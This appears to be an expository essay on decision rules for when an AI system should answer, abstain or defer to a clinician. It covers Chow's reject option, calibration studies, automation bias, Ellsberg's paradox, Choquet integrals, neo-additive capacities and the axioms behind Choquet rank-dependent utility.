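# When an AI system should abstain or defer: decision rules from non-additive beliefs and ambiguity aversion

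## The choice between acting, abstaining and deferring

A system making a decision under uncertainty can act, abstain or defer. Acting might mean giving an answer. Abstaining means giving no answer or taking no action, with a payoff known in advance. Deferring means passing the decision to a person or another overseer, who may also err. Engineers have written rules for answering and abstaining since the 1950s, and most of those rules assume that the system's chance of being right is known. Economists and philosophers have separately studied choice when such chances are unknown or only partly known, which they call "ambiguity". They use "risk" for uncertainty whose probabilities are known.

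Hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath, commonly have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease, and some have more than one. Each condition needs a different drug. Suppose a model reads a patient's X-ray and laboratory results to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. It can return a diagnosis, and the ward gives or withholds antibiotics accordingly. It can return nothing, and the ward follows its standing protocol. Or it can page a doctor, whose time costs money and who also misses some pneumonias.

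### The rule for a known probability

Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one −L, and abstaining s. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)L. That is at least s exactly when

p ≥ (L + s) / (1 + L).

If L = 4 and s = 0, one wrong diagnosis cancels four right ones, and the threshold is 0.8. The expected score for answering is 0.5 at p = 0.9 and −0.5 at p = 0.7, so the model should abstain in the second case.

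C. Chow introduced this "reject option" in 1957. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which gives the form that later work cites, describes the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate. Chow's version assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a fixed loss c to a rejection, and answers when p is at least 1 − c. This agrees with the version above because, relative to the payoff of a right answer, abstaining loses 1 − s and an error loses 1 + L, so c is (1 − s)/(1 + L), here 0.2. With only two possible labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least a half, so the rule never abstains if c is a half or more, as Jiang (2026) points out in *Answer or Abstain*.

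Recent work on language models applies the same rule with different scoring schemes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing a threshold t into the prompt, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake and nothing for "I don't know"; a threshold of 0.8 gives the penalty of 4 used above. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a mistake and zero for abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a wording in which abstaining scores t and a mistake scores zero. In each case, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p exceeds t.

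How well the rule works in practice depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's model that assigns a probability to each of several offered answers. On one leaderboard's sample, 81.5% of all its answers were correct, as were 95.0% of the 68% of answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −4 and no answer 0, the model averages about 0.08 per question when it answers everything and 0.51 when it answers only at a confidence of 0.8 or more. Cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.46 and 0.49, so the textbook threshold of 0.8 is the best of those the company tabulated for this sample. The model is well calibrated overall, with an average gap of 2.0 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On knowledge questions the gap is 7.5 points, so a confidence of 0.8 is a less reliable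 guide to accuracy there.

### What changes when a person takes over

Unlike abstaining, deferring has an uncertain payoff. Suppose the doctor is right with probability h, the doctor's errors carry the same loss L as the model's, and a consultation reduces the payoff by k. Deferring is then worth h − (1 − h)L − k. For L = 4, h = 0.9 and k = 0.1, this is 0.4, which beats abstaining at zero. It also raises the bar for the model's own answer, since putting 0.4 in place of s lifts the threshold from 0.8 to 0.88. If the doctor is right only 80% of the time, deferring is worth −0.1, and the ward would do better with no answer. The survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) sets up the general problem in much the same way, with a separate loss for the human expert that can be positive even when the expert is right, because it includes the loss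 from asking.

The formula assumes that h stays the same when the model hands over the case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on the illness described above. They gave 259 clinicians written cases, first without any model, and the clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment. Some of them then saw a model's predictions for part of each case and, where a prediction was unreliable, the message "the model defers to you". Where they saw this message, they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment. The rate of unneeded treatment barely changed (40% before, 41% after). Every participant in this group had first ticked a box confirming that the message expressed no view on the diagnosis, so a simple misunderstanding is not the obvious explanation,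 though the study cannot rule it out. These clinicians also saw predictions for some conditions and none for others, and a model that hands over the whole case might have a different effect. Still, h under deferral differed from h without a model, so a designer who takes the doctor's accuracy from old records may overrate deferral.

A second reason to keep the options apart is that a single label such as "abstain" covers both patients for whom one more test would settle the matter and patients who need a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, separated these cases by letting three language models diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence, or hand over to a clinician. All three models received the same 200 states of evidence from synthetic patient records, and at least two of them chose different actions in 137 of those states. A yes-or-no abstention score would have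 hidden part of that disagreement.

The literature uses "abstention" and "deferral" loosely. Jabbour and colleagues treat "selective prediction" and "AI deferral" as names for the same thing. Allahyar and colleagues use "deferral" for a cut-off that the calling application imposes afterwards, and "abstention" for an "I don't know" option that the model has learned to pick. Their distinction concerns who applies the rule, but the one that matters for the payoffs is whether a fallible person then decides.

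### When the chances are only partly specified

Chow's result assumes that the class probabilities are known. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) notes that the optimal rule for the classical reject option in general uses the true distribution, which nobody building a system has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

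"Partly specified" can mean at least three things. One is that only a range is known, as when an audit places the pneumonia model's accuracy for a certain kind of patient between 0.70 and 0.88. With L = 4, the expected payoff of answering is then between −0.5 and 0.4, and the accuracy threshold of 0.8 falls within the audited range.

The accuracy figure can also be exact but come from other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or calibrated on and the cases it meets in use. Moon fitted a confidence cut-off for open language models on one trivia dataset and applied it to another. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the transferred cut-off scored lower than a much cruder method, a prompt instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

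The payoffs can also be unknown. Suppose p is known to be 0.85, but the hospital has not settled whether a missed pneumonia is 4 or 9 times as bad as a correct diagnosis is good. The thresholds for acting are then 0.8 and 0.9, so the first reward function recommends acting and the second recommends against it. Further measurement of the model's accuracy would not resolve this conflict.

Averaging over the range of possible accuracies can lead to different decisions from the same information, depending on the scale used. If belief is spread evenly over accuracies from 0.70 to 0.88, the mean is 0.79 and the model abstains. But it is as reasonable to spread belief evenly over the odds of being right, which run from 7:3 to 22:3. The mean accuracy is then about 0.82, and the model answers. John Maynard Keynes raised this objection in 1921 against the principle that equal ignorance warrants equal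 probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, illustrate it with a weight whose volume and density cannot both be evenly distributed. The objection applies when belief is spread evenly for lack of an opinion. A person with a considered opinion about the accuracy can still average over that opinion.

### Savage's framework and Ellsberg's urn

The classical case for always using a single probability comes from Leonard Savage's work of 1954. Savage's framework has states, which are complete descriptions of how the relevant part of the world might be, and acts, which are options described by the outcome they give in each state. For the ward, with a consultation costing 0.1, four states are enough:

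| Act | Both right | Only the model right | Only the doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0.9 | −4.1 | 0.9 | −4.1 |

Abstaining is the only act that has the same outcome in every state. The same framework can represent uncertainty about the reward function if each state also specifies which candidate function is correct, but someone must then put the candidates on a common scale.

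Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. There is a utility for each outcome and a single probability measure over states, and the preferred act is the one with the higher probability-weighted sum of utilities. The preferences reveal the probabilities. The most important axiom here is the sure-thing principle. If two acts give the same outcomes whenever some event happens, what those shared outcomes are should not affect which act is better.

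Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that break these axioms. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion (the original had black in place of blue). One ball will come out, and each bet pays $100 or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
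| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer A to B, and D to C. Ellsberg predicted this and, as Machina and Siniscalchi report, experimenters have confirmed it.

No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B means that red is more probable than blue. Preferring D to C means that blue or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and because the probabilities of separate colours add up, blue must then be more probable than red. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet has the same two prizes, so any expected-utility maximizer who likes money chooses the bet more likely to win. Averaging over the possible mixtures of blue and yellow gives blue a probability of one third, which implies indifference within each pair.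 The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because A and B both pay nothing on yellow, C and D both pay $100 on yellow, and changing only that shared payment reverses the preference.

A and D both have a known chance of winning. A preference for known chances over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg described the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly", which suggests that it is not simply a mistake, but whether it is rational remains in dispute. On the ward, answering with an accuracy somewhere between 0.70 and 0.88 closely resembles a bet on blue, while abstaining has a payoff known in advance. Deferring may resemble either, depending on whether the doctor's error rate is better or worse known than the model's.

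Later theorists found axioms that permit Ellsberg's pattern. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) recounts that in 1989 David Schmeidler replaced the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition and obtained a utility together with a capacity. A capacity gives each event a weight from 0 to 1 that never falls as the event grows, but the weights of mutually exclusive events need not add up to the weight of their union. For example, blue and yellow might each have a weight of 1/4 while "blue or yellow" has 2/3. For one family of preferences of this kind, *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) proves that an event's weight equals its matching probability, which is the known chance at which a bet on a random device is as good as a bet on the event.

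Can axioms like these justify a rule for when an AI system should abstain or defer, and do learned systems satisfy them? There is reason to doubt that learned systems do, even before considering ambiguity. In Moon's tests of twelve checkpoints of small open models, adding a prompt line that offered "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

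Few papers directly address the justification for abstaining or deferring under ambiguity. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) comes close. It presents a classifier that abstains when the bounds on a score do not determine its sign, but describes this rule as "grounded in conventional probability". No published system appears to derive a deferral rule from the ambiguity axioms as a whole. Existing work includes theorems about preferences and measurements of models and clinicians, but the connection between the theorems and the measurements is so far only inferred.

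## Computing the abstention rule from a capacity

A system that uses a capacity can average payoffs with the Choquet integral. It cannot simply multiply each payoff by the weight of its event and sum the results, because the weights of a capacity need not be additive. When they are additive, the integral equals the ordinary expected value. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) traces the integral, which Schmeidler's theory uses, to Gustave Choquet's work of 1954.

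### One integral, step by step

A capacity ν gives weight 0 to the impossible event and weight 1 to the certain one, and adding outcomes to an event never lowers its weight (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025, *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*).

Suppose a system's answer can be right, wrong but harmless, or harmful, with payoffs of 10, 0 and −50, and that abstaining pays 0. Let ν(right) = 0.7 and ν(right or harmless) = 0.9. The calculation starts from the worst payoff and climbs:

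1. Whatever happens, the answer pays at least −50.
2. It pays 50 more than that if it is right or harmless. This event has weight 0.9, which adds 45.
3. It pays a further 10 if it is right. This event has weight 0.7, which adds 7.

The value is −50 + 45 + 7 = 2, so the system answers. If the two weights were 0.5 and 0.85, the value would be −50 + 42.5 + 5 = −2.5, and the system would abstain.

In general, let an act pay x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on down to xₙ on Eₙ, with the payoffs in descending order. Its Choquet integral is

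xₙ + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)·ν(E₁ or … or Eₙ₋₁) + … + (x₁ − x₂)·ν(E₁).

The same number is also a weighted average of the payoffs. Each outcome's weight is how much the capacity rises when that outcome is added to the set of better ones. Here "right" has weight 0.7, "harmless" has 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and "harmful" has 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the weighted payoffs are 7, 0 and −5, which again sum to 2. These decision weights sum to 1 and look like a probability distribution, but they apply only to acts whose payoffs put the outcomes in this order. *Neo-additive capacities and updating* (Eichberger, Grant and Lefort, 2009) describes one such distribution for each ordering.

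A bet that the answer will be harmful reverses the ranking of the outcomes, and its value depends on ν(harmful), which the calculation above did not use. If ν(harmful) is 0, which is possible, the harmful outcome has a weight of 0.1 when it is the worst outcome and 0 when it is the best, whereas an ordinary probability would give it the same weight in both cases.

*Aggregate then evaluate* gives another interpretation of the integral. For each amount x, it treats ν(payoff above x) as the chance of getting more than x. This gives the act an ordinary distribution of payoffs, and the Choquet integral is the mean of that distribution.

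### When the integral is a worst case

The core of a capacity is the set of probability measures consistent with its weights, meaning those that give every event at least the weight the capacity gives it. In the three-outcome example, the core depends on the weights of the remaining events, and a theory of evidence offers a natural way to set them. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews this theory, which divides a body of evidence into shares called masses. Suppose that a mass of 0.7 supports "right", 0.2 supports only "right or harmless", and 0.1 supports nothing in particular. An event's weight is the total mass of the evidence that implies it, so "right" gets 0.7 and "right or harmless" gets 0.9, as before, and "harmful" gets 0.

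The core then contains every distribution with a probability of at least 0.7 for "right" and at most 0.1 for "harmful". The expected payoff over this set ranges from 2 to 10, and the lowest value is the Choquet integral. Denœux's formula for the lower expectation gives the same number by taking the worst payoff compatible with each piece of evidence: 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = 2.

This agreement does not hold for every capacity. It requires the capacity to be supermodular, which means that for all events A and B,

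ν(A) + ν(B) ≤ ν(A or B) + ν(A and B).

Economists often call a supermodular capacity convex. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, recall Schmeidler's theorem that a capacity is supermodular exactly when its core is not empty and the Choquet integral of every act is the act's lowest expected value over the core. For a supermodular capacity, maximizing the Choquet integral is therefore the same as maxmin expected utility, which picks the act with the highest minimum expected utility over a set of distributions.

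A designer who sets the weights by hand can easily break the inequality. Suppose an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls, and the designer gives "red or blue" and "blue or yellow" a weight of 0.8 each and blue alone a weight of 0.5. The left side of the inequality is then 1.6 and the right side is 1.5. The two larger weights leave at most 0.2 each for yellow and red, so every distribution in the core gives blue at least 0.6. But the Choquet integral of a bet that pays 1 on blue is 0.5, so the rule values the bet below the worst case that its own weights allow.

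### The threshold for a right-or-wrong answer

Return to an answer that is worth 1 if right and −L if wrong. The worst payoff is −L, and the only step up is worth 1 + L, with weight ν(right). The value of answering is therefore

−L + (1 + L)·ν(right).

Abstaining pays s in every state, so its Choquet integral is s for any capacity. Answering is at least as good when

ν(right) ≥ (L + s) / (1 + L).

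This is the earlier threshold with ν(right) in place of p. If several possible answers have the same payoffs, the system compares the highest ν among them with the threshold.

An audit places the pneumonia model's accuracy between 0.70 and 0.88. If we set ν(right) to the bottom of that range and L = 4, answering is worth −0.5, so the model abstains. With this formula, we don't have to choose between averaging over accuracies and averaging over odds, which gave opposite decisions. The drawback is that the top of the range no longer affects the decision, so the model would also abstain if the audit had found a range of 0.70 to 0.99.

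### Abstaining when no probability recommends it

So far, the capacity has only lowered the number that goes into a familiar rule. A case with two possible answers shows a larger difference. Suppose the question is whether A is true, and a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and abstaining 0. In Chow's terms, rejection then has a loss of 0.5. Under a single probability, abstaining is never strictly best, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

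Now let ν(A) = ν(not A) = 0.4. Either answer is worth −1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the system abstains. The core contains every probability of A from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case for answering "A" is 0.4 and the worst case for answering "not A" is 0.6, but no single distribution gives both answers a negative expected value. *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2019) gives a similar example from game theory, where players are uncertain about each other and ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of actions that a player can rationally choose.

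Economists first studied this kind of abstention in financial markets. Dow and Werlang, in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, showed that an ambiguity-averse investor has a range of prices at which they should neither buy an asset nor sell it short. Under standard expected utility there is only one such price. Chateauneuf and Ventura repeat an example by Mukerji and Tallon, in which an asset pays 1 in a low state and 3 in a high state, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4. Buying it is worth 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. Selling it short means owing 1 or 3, which is worth −3 + 2 × 0.3 = −2.4. The investor therefore neither buys nor sells short at any price between 1.8 and 2.4. Answering "A" is like buying a claim on A, and answering "not A" is like selling it.

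Chateauneuf and Ventura also found the exact condition for this behaviour. If the investor's utility is concave (the investor does not seek risk), it is enough that ν(A) + ν(not A) is at most 1 for every event A. This condition is weaker than supermodularity, so a system can have good reason to decline both sides of a bet even if its valuations are not worst cases over any set of distributions.

The result depends on excluding random answers. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin to choose between "A" and "not A". It has an even chance of being right whichever is true, so its expected payoff is 0 in both states, the same as for abstaining. If a wrong answer lost only 0.5, the coin's expected payoff would be 0.25 in both states, which beats abstaining, even with ν(A) = ν(not A) = 0.3, where either answer on its own is worth −0.05. If a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains, the coin's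 expected payoff is negative and abstaining can be strictly best, but it can also be strictly best then for a single probability near one half. So if random answers are allowed, ambiguity does not make abstaining between two answers strictly best at any payoffs where it could not already be strictly best under a single probability.

*Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* recommends such a random choice when the data leave the answer open and abstaining is impossible. But once the coin has landed on "A", the system faces an ordinary bet worth −0.2 and would rather abstain than follow through, if it still can. A hospital might also reasonably refuse to let a coin choose a diagnosis. The case for abstaining at these payoffs therefore rests partly on objections to random answers.

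### The neo-additive capacity

A general capacity needs a weight for every event. With ten states, there are 1,022 events besides the impossible and the certain one, too many to set individually. *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind* (Chateauneuf, Grant and Eichberger, 2003; usually cited in its published version of 2007) introduced neo-additive capacities, which need only a probability P and two further numbers. "Neo" stands for "non-extreme-outcome", because the weights add up except where the best or worst outcome is involved.

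The number δ, from 0 to 1, measures distrust of P, and α, also from 0 to 1, measures pessimism. For every event E that the system regards as neither impossible nor certain,

ν(E) = (1 − δ)·P(E) + δ·(1 − α).

The Choquet integral of an act is then

(1 − δ) × expected payoff + δ × [α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff].

At δ = 0 this is ordinary expected value. At δ = 1 the probability has no influence, and only the best and worst payoffs count. Notation varies between papers. Chateauneuf and colleagues write γ for δα and λ for δ(1 − α). *Security Games with Ambiguous Beliefs of Agents* (Khani and Afsharchi, 2015) uses α for the weight on the best outcome, so a high α means optimism.

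In the running example of the pneumonia model, a wrong diagnosis has utility −L = −4, abstaining has utility 0, and the model's stated probability of being right is 0.9. If that probability is taken at face value, answering has an expected utility of 0.5. This example assumes δ = 0.15 and α = 1, leaving aside for now where δ comes from and whether so much pessimism is justified. Then ν(right) = 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is below the threshold of 0.8. Answering is worth −4 + 5 × 0.765 = −0.175, so the model abstains. The other formula gives the same value: 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × (−4) = −0.175. At a stated probability of 0.9, the model would answer only if δ were at most 1/9.

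With α = 1 the capacity is supermodular. Its core contains every mixture of 85% of the stated distribution with 15% of any other, so the chance of being right ranges from 0.765 to 0.915. With α below 1 and δ above 0, the classification by Eichberger and colleagues implies that the capacity is no longer supermodular and its integral is no longer a worst case. But ν(A) + ν(not A) equals 1 + δ(1 − 2α), which is at most 1 when α is at least 0.5, so the no-trade condition of Chateauneuf and Ventura still holds for those values. In the running example, the model abstains when α is above about 0.77. At α = 0.5, ν(right) is 0.84 and answering has a value of 0.2.

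Software for rules of this kind exists. The running example with α = 1 corresponds to masses of 0.765 for "right", 0.085 for "wrong" and 0.15 for neither. For these masses, Denœux's generalized Hurwicz criterion, which mixes the lower and upper expected payoffs in the proportions α and 1 − α, gives exactly the neo-additive value. *decision {evclass}*, the manual page for a function in Denœux's software package, lists a rule of the same form for expected losses, as well as the two extremes.

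*Introduction to the evclass package* (2023) demonstrates the two extreme rules on measurements of iris flowers from three species, with a loss of 1 for naming the wrong species and 0.3 for rejecting the case. The cautious rule minimizes the highest expected loss, so it names a species only if the evidence gives that species a weight of at least 0.7. The optimistic rule minimizes the lowest expected loss, so it requires only that the evidence against the species weigh no more than 0.3. One example on the manual page has two classes with masses of 0.1 each and a mass of 0.8 assigned to neither. With the same loss of 0.3 for rejection, the cautious rule would reject this case, while the optimistic rule would pick a class despite the near absence of evidence.

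### The worst outcome on the list

Because δα multiplies the worst payoff directly, the neo-additive rule is very sensitive to which outcomes the designer lists. Chateauneuf and colleagues point out that an event with zero probability can still affect an act's value if the worst outcome occurs in that event, unless the decision maker treats the event as impossible.

Suppose the hospital adds to its list a fatal reaction to an unneeded antibiotic, with a payoff of −50. Its estimated probability is zero because no such case is on record. The expected payoff of answering is still 0.5, but the Choquet value falls from −0.175 to 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 50 = −7.075. The model would now answer only if δ were below 0.01.

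*Worst-case expected utility* (2015) interprets a special case of the neo-additive model in a way that makes this behaviour less strange. Here the decision maker applies expected utility to an enlarged problem, in which a worst-case scenario stands in for contingencies that nobody has foreseen. The parameter δ is then roughly the chance that the list of contingencies is incomplete. A hospital may reasonably fear unforeseen contingencies, but it still has to put a figure on how bad they can be, and that figure can determine whether the AI model ever answers.

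### Why a constant δ adds little

If δ is the same for every patient and α = 1, the condition for answering is (1 − δ)p ≥ 0.8. With δ = 0.15, this means p ≥ 0.8/0.85 = 16/17, or about 0.94. Chow's rule gives the same cut-off with L = 16, so a ward that fully accepted the stated probabilities but considered a wrong diagnosis 16 times as bad as a right one is good would answer and abstain for the same patients. If L = 4 and δ is above 0.2, ν(right) is below 0.8 for every stated probability, and the model abstains for every patient, unless it treats error as impossible.

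A constant δ also leaves the order of the patients unchanged. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common way to display a classifier's performance, a curve of its error rate against its rejection rate. Any constant δ selects a point on the curve that an ordinary confidence cut-off could have reached. For a single right-or-wrong answer with fixed payoffs, the capacity does distinct work only if δ changes with the input. The following cases all have L = 4, α = 1 and a payoff of 0 for abstaining:

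| Stated probability | δ | ν(right) | Value of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.50 | Answer |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.765 | −0.175 | Abstain |
| 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.836 | 0.18 | Answer |
| 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.782 | −0.09 | Abstain |

In the last two rows, the model answers at a stated probability of 0.88 and abstains at 0.92. No cut-off on the stated probability can produce both decisions, but they make sense if the first patient resembles those in the training data and the second does not.

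*Pattern Classification using Belief Functions*, a 2002 set of slides by Denœux, describes a classifier with this property. It treats each training example as evidence about the new case. The less the example resembles the new case, the more of its mass moves from the example's own class to the whole set of classes. For an input unlike anything in the training data, almost all the mass goes to the whole set, which corresponds to a δ close to 1.

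Even with a varying δ, an abstention can be explained without ambiguity. Someone who assigned a single probability of 0.782 to the model being right about the last patient in the table would also abstain. The two beliefs differ over bets on the model being wrong. Under the single probability, the chance of an error is 0.218, so a ticket that pays 1 if the model is wrong is worth buying at 0.15. Under the capacity, an error has a weight of only 0.85 × 0.08 = 0.068, so the ticket is not worth that price. On the ward, betting on an error means making the opposite diagnosis, and at L = 4 neither belief justifies that. The decisions for this patient would therefore not reveal which belief the system held.

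## What the axioms require

The rules so far assume that the system ranks its options by a Choquet integral. Theorists justify the integral by deriving it from axioms, conditions on preferences that a designer can accept or reject one at a time.

Schmeidler circulated the first such derivation in 1982 and published it in 1989. In his framework, an act yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state instead of a definite outcome, and the decision maker values these lotteries by expected utility. This makes the mathematics easier, because one can average two acts by averaging their lotteries state by state. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025) object in *Source Theory* that such two-stage acts are too complex for most tests and applications, and that the framework excludes anyone who departs from expected utility when the probabilities are known.

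In 1987, Itzhak Gilboa returned to Savage's setting, where each state gives a definite outcome. Sarin and Wakker (1992), in *A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility*, then distinguished unambiguous events, whose probabilities add up, from ambiguous events, whose weights need not. They derive even the unambiguous probabilities from preferences. Van Oosten and Wang take those probabilities as given, which suits an engineer who can test a random number generator before asking a system anything.

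### Six axioms

In this setting, an act assigns a real number, such as an amount of money or a number of points, to each state. These numbers are not yet utilities. Some of the events form an unambiguous source, with a known probability measure P. The source is atomless, meaning that an event of probability p contains events of every smaller probability. A tested device that draws a number between 0 and 1 approximates such a source. The preferences must be transitive and rank every pair of acts, including many acts that a hospital would not offer.

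Suppose the hospital adds "device cases" to the model's queue, which are test cases where the device determines which diagnosis counts as correct. If "pneumonia" is correct whenever the device's number is below 0.9, that answer has a known 0.9 chance of being right. As before, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. X ≿ Y means that X is at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y that X is strictly better, and X ~ Y that the two are equally good.

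Risk conformity concerns the device alone:

If X and Y depend only on the source and have the same distribution of payoffs under P, then X ~ Y.

Suppose "pneumonia" is correct in one device case when the number is below 0.9, and in another when the number is above 0.1. The chance of being right is 0.9 in both cases, so a system violates the axiom if it strictly prefers to answer in the first and strictly prefers to abstain in the second.

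Monotonicity covers all acts, ambiguous or not:

If X(ω) ≥ Y(ω) in every state ω, then X ≿ Y.

If a system strictly prefers to answer when the penalty for an error is 4, it cannot strictly prefer to abstain when the penalty for the same error is 2 and nothing else has changed.

Strict risk monotonicity adds a strict version for the source:

If X and Y depend only on the source, and X pays at least as much as Y with probability 1 and more with positive probability, then X ≻ Y.

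If a system is indifferent between answering and abstaining at a known 0.80 chance of being right, it must strictly prefer to answer at 0.81. A system that rounds known chances to the nearest tenth breaks this axiom.

Continuity rules out jumps:

If the payoffs of the acts Y₁, Y₂, … stay within common bounds and converge to those of Y in every state, and X ≿ Yₙ for every n, then X ≿ Y. The same holds with ≿ reversed.

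Continuity rules out absolute vetoes, such as a hospital rule that forbids any answer with a chance of a fatal error, however small. Suppose an answer has a payoff of −50 when the device shows a number below 1/n, and 1 otherwise. The rule prefers abstaining for every n. But as n grows, the payoff in each state eventually becomes 1 and stays there, and the rule allows an answer whose payoff is always 1. The rule therefore violates continuity, and a hospital that wants it has to impose it from outside the theory.

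These four axioms already guarantee that every act has a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that is exactly as good as the act. Risk symmetry uses this. Write [x, z] for the certainty equivalent of a coin flip, made with the device, that pays x on heads and z on tails. Then for any payoffs x ≥ y, with z and z′ between them:

The decision maker is indifferent between two coin flips. The first pays [x, z] on heads and [z′, y] on tails, and the second pays [x, z′] on heads and [z, y] on tails.

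Swapping the two middle payoffs makes no difference. For example, the best payoff could be 1 for a right answer, the worst −4 for an undetected error, and the middle two 0 for abstaining and −2 for an error that a nurse catches in time. An expected-value maximizer values both arrangements at −1.25. The axiom also allows pessimism about coin flips. If the system gives the better side of every flip a weight of only 0.4, the first arrangement is worth −3.2 + 0.4 × 3.6 = −1.76 and the second is worth −2.4 + 0.4 × 1.6 = −1.76.

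The remaining axiom needs a way to average payoffs without assuming that a point is always worth the same. Van Oosten and Wang define the subjective midpoint of x and y as the payoff z for which a flip between x and y is exactly as good as a flip between [x, z] and [z, y]. In the theorem below, z turns out to have a utility halfway between those of x and y, even for someone who is pessimistic about flips. Write ½X ⊕ ½Z for the act that pays the midpoint of X and Z in each state. Subjective comonotonic independence is then:

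If X, Y and Z are pairwise comonotonic and X ~ Y, then ½X ⊕ ½Z ~ ½Y ⊕ ½Z.

Two acts are comonotonic if they never rank two states in opposite orders, so neither hedges the other. Suppose utility is linear, answering pays 1 if the model is right and −4 if it is wrong, and abstaining pays 0. If ν(right) = 0.8, answering is exactly as good as abstaining. Suppose there is also a bonus that pays 2 if the model is right and 0 otherwise. A half-and-half mixture of answering and the bonus pays 1.5 if the model is right and −2 if it is wrong, so it is worth −2 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 0.8. A half-and-half mixture of abstaining and the bonus pays 1 or 0, and is also worth 0.8.

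The tie breaks if the bonus is replaced with insurance that pays 5 when the model is wrong, and ν(wrong) = 0.1. Mixed with answering, the insurance guarantees 0.5. Mixed with abstaining, it pays 2.5 if the model is wrong and nothing otherwise, which is worth only 0.25. The difference arises because the insurance hedges the risk of answering, whereas abstaining carries no risk to hedge. Expected utility would require the tie to survive, as it does if ν(wrong) = 0.2. The axiom does not require this, because answering and the insurance are not comonotonic, so it allows ambiguity aversion.

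### The representation theorem

Van Oosten and Wang prove that a preference satisfies the six axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a distortion function g and a capacity ν such that

X ≿ Y exactly when ∫u(X) d(g∘ν) ≥ ∫u(Y) d(g∘ν).

Both sides are Choquet integrals, and each event A has the weight g(ν(A)). The functions u and g are continuous and strictly increasing, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The capacity ν is also continuous and equals P on the source. The preference determines g and ν uniquely, and u up to the choice of zero and unit. This model is called Choquet rank-dependent utility.

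The proof starts from an earlier theorem of Ghirardato and colleagues, which yields u and a capacity W for acts with finitely many payoffs. Risk conformity implies that source events with the same probability have the same W, so W is a function g of P on the source. Strict risk monotonicity makes g strictly increasing, so one can invert it and define ν as g⁻¹(W). Continuity then extends the result to all bounded acts.

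For a right-or-wrong diagnosis, the theorem gives this condition for answering:

g(ν(right)) ≥ [u(s) − u(−L)] / [u(1) − u(−L)].

The earlier threshold, (L + s)/(1 + L), applies when g(p) = p and the payoffs are already utilities, so the six axioms alone don't imply the previous section's rule. With linear utility and g(p) = p², a system with a known 0.85 chance of being right would treat it as about 0.72 and abstain, even though nothing is ambiguous.

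Choquet expected utility also requires that the system maximize expected utility on the source. The standard way to ensure this is to restrict von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom to acts that depend on the device. The axiom then says that mixing two such acts with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. The system with g(p) = p² violates this. It values answering at −0.39 and abstaining at 0. Suppose a fair coin, flipped with the device, awards a score of 1 on heads whatever the system does. Answering then scores 1 with a known chance of 0.925 and is worth −4 + 5 × 0.925² = 0.28, while abstaining is worth 0.5² = 0.25. The award on heads is the same for either decision, yet adding the coin makes the system answer instead of abstain. Most designers would probably want to exclude that, and they give up little by adding the axiom.

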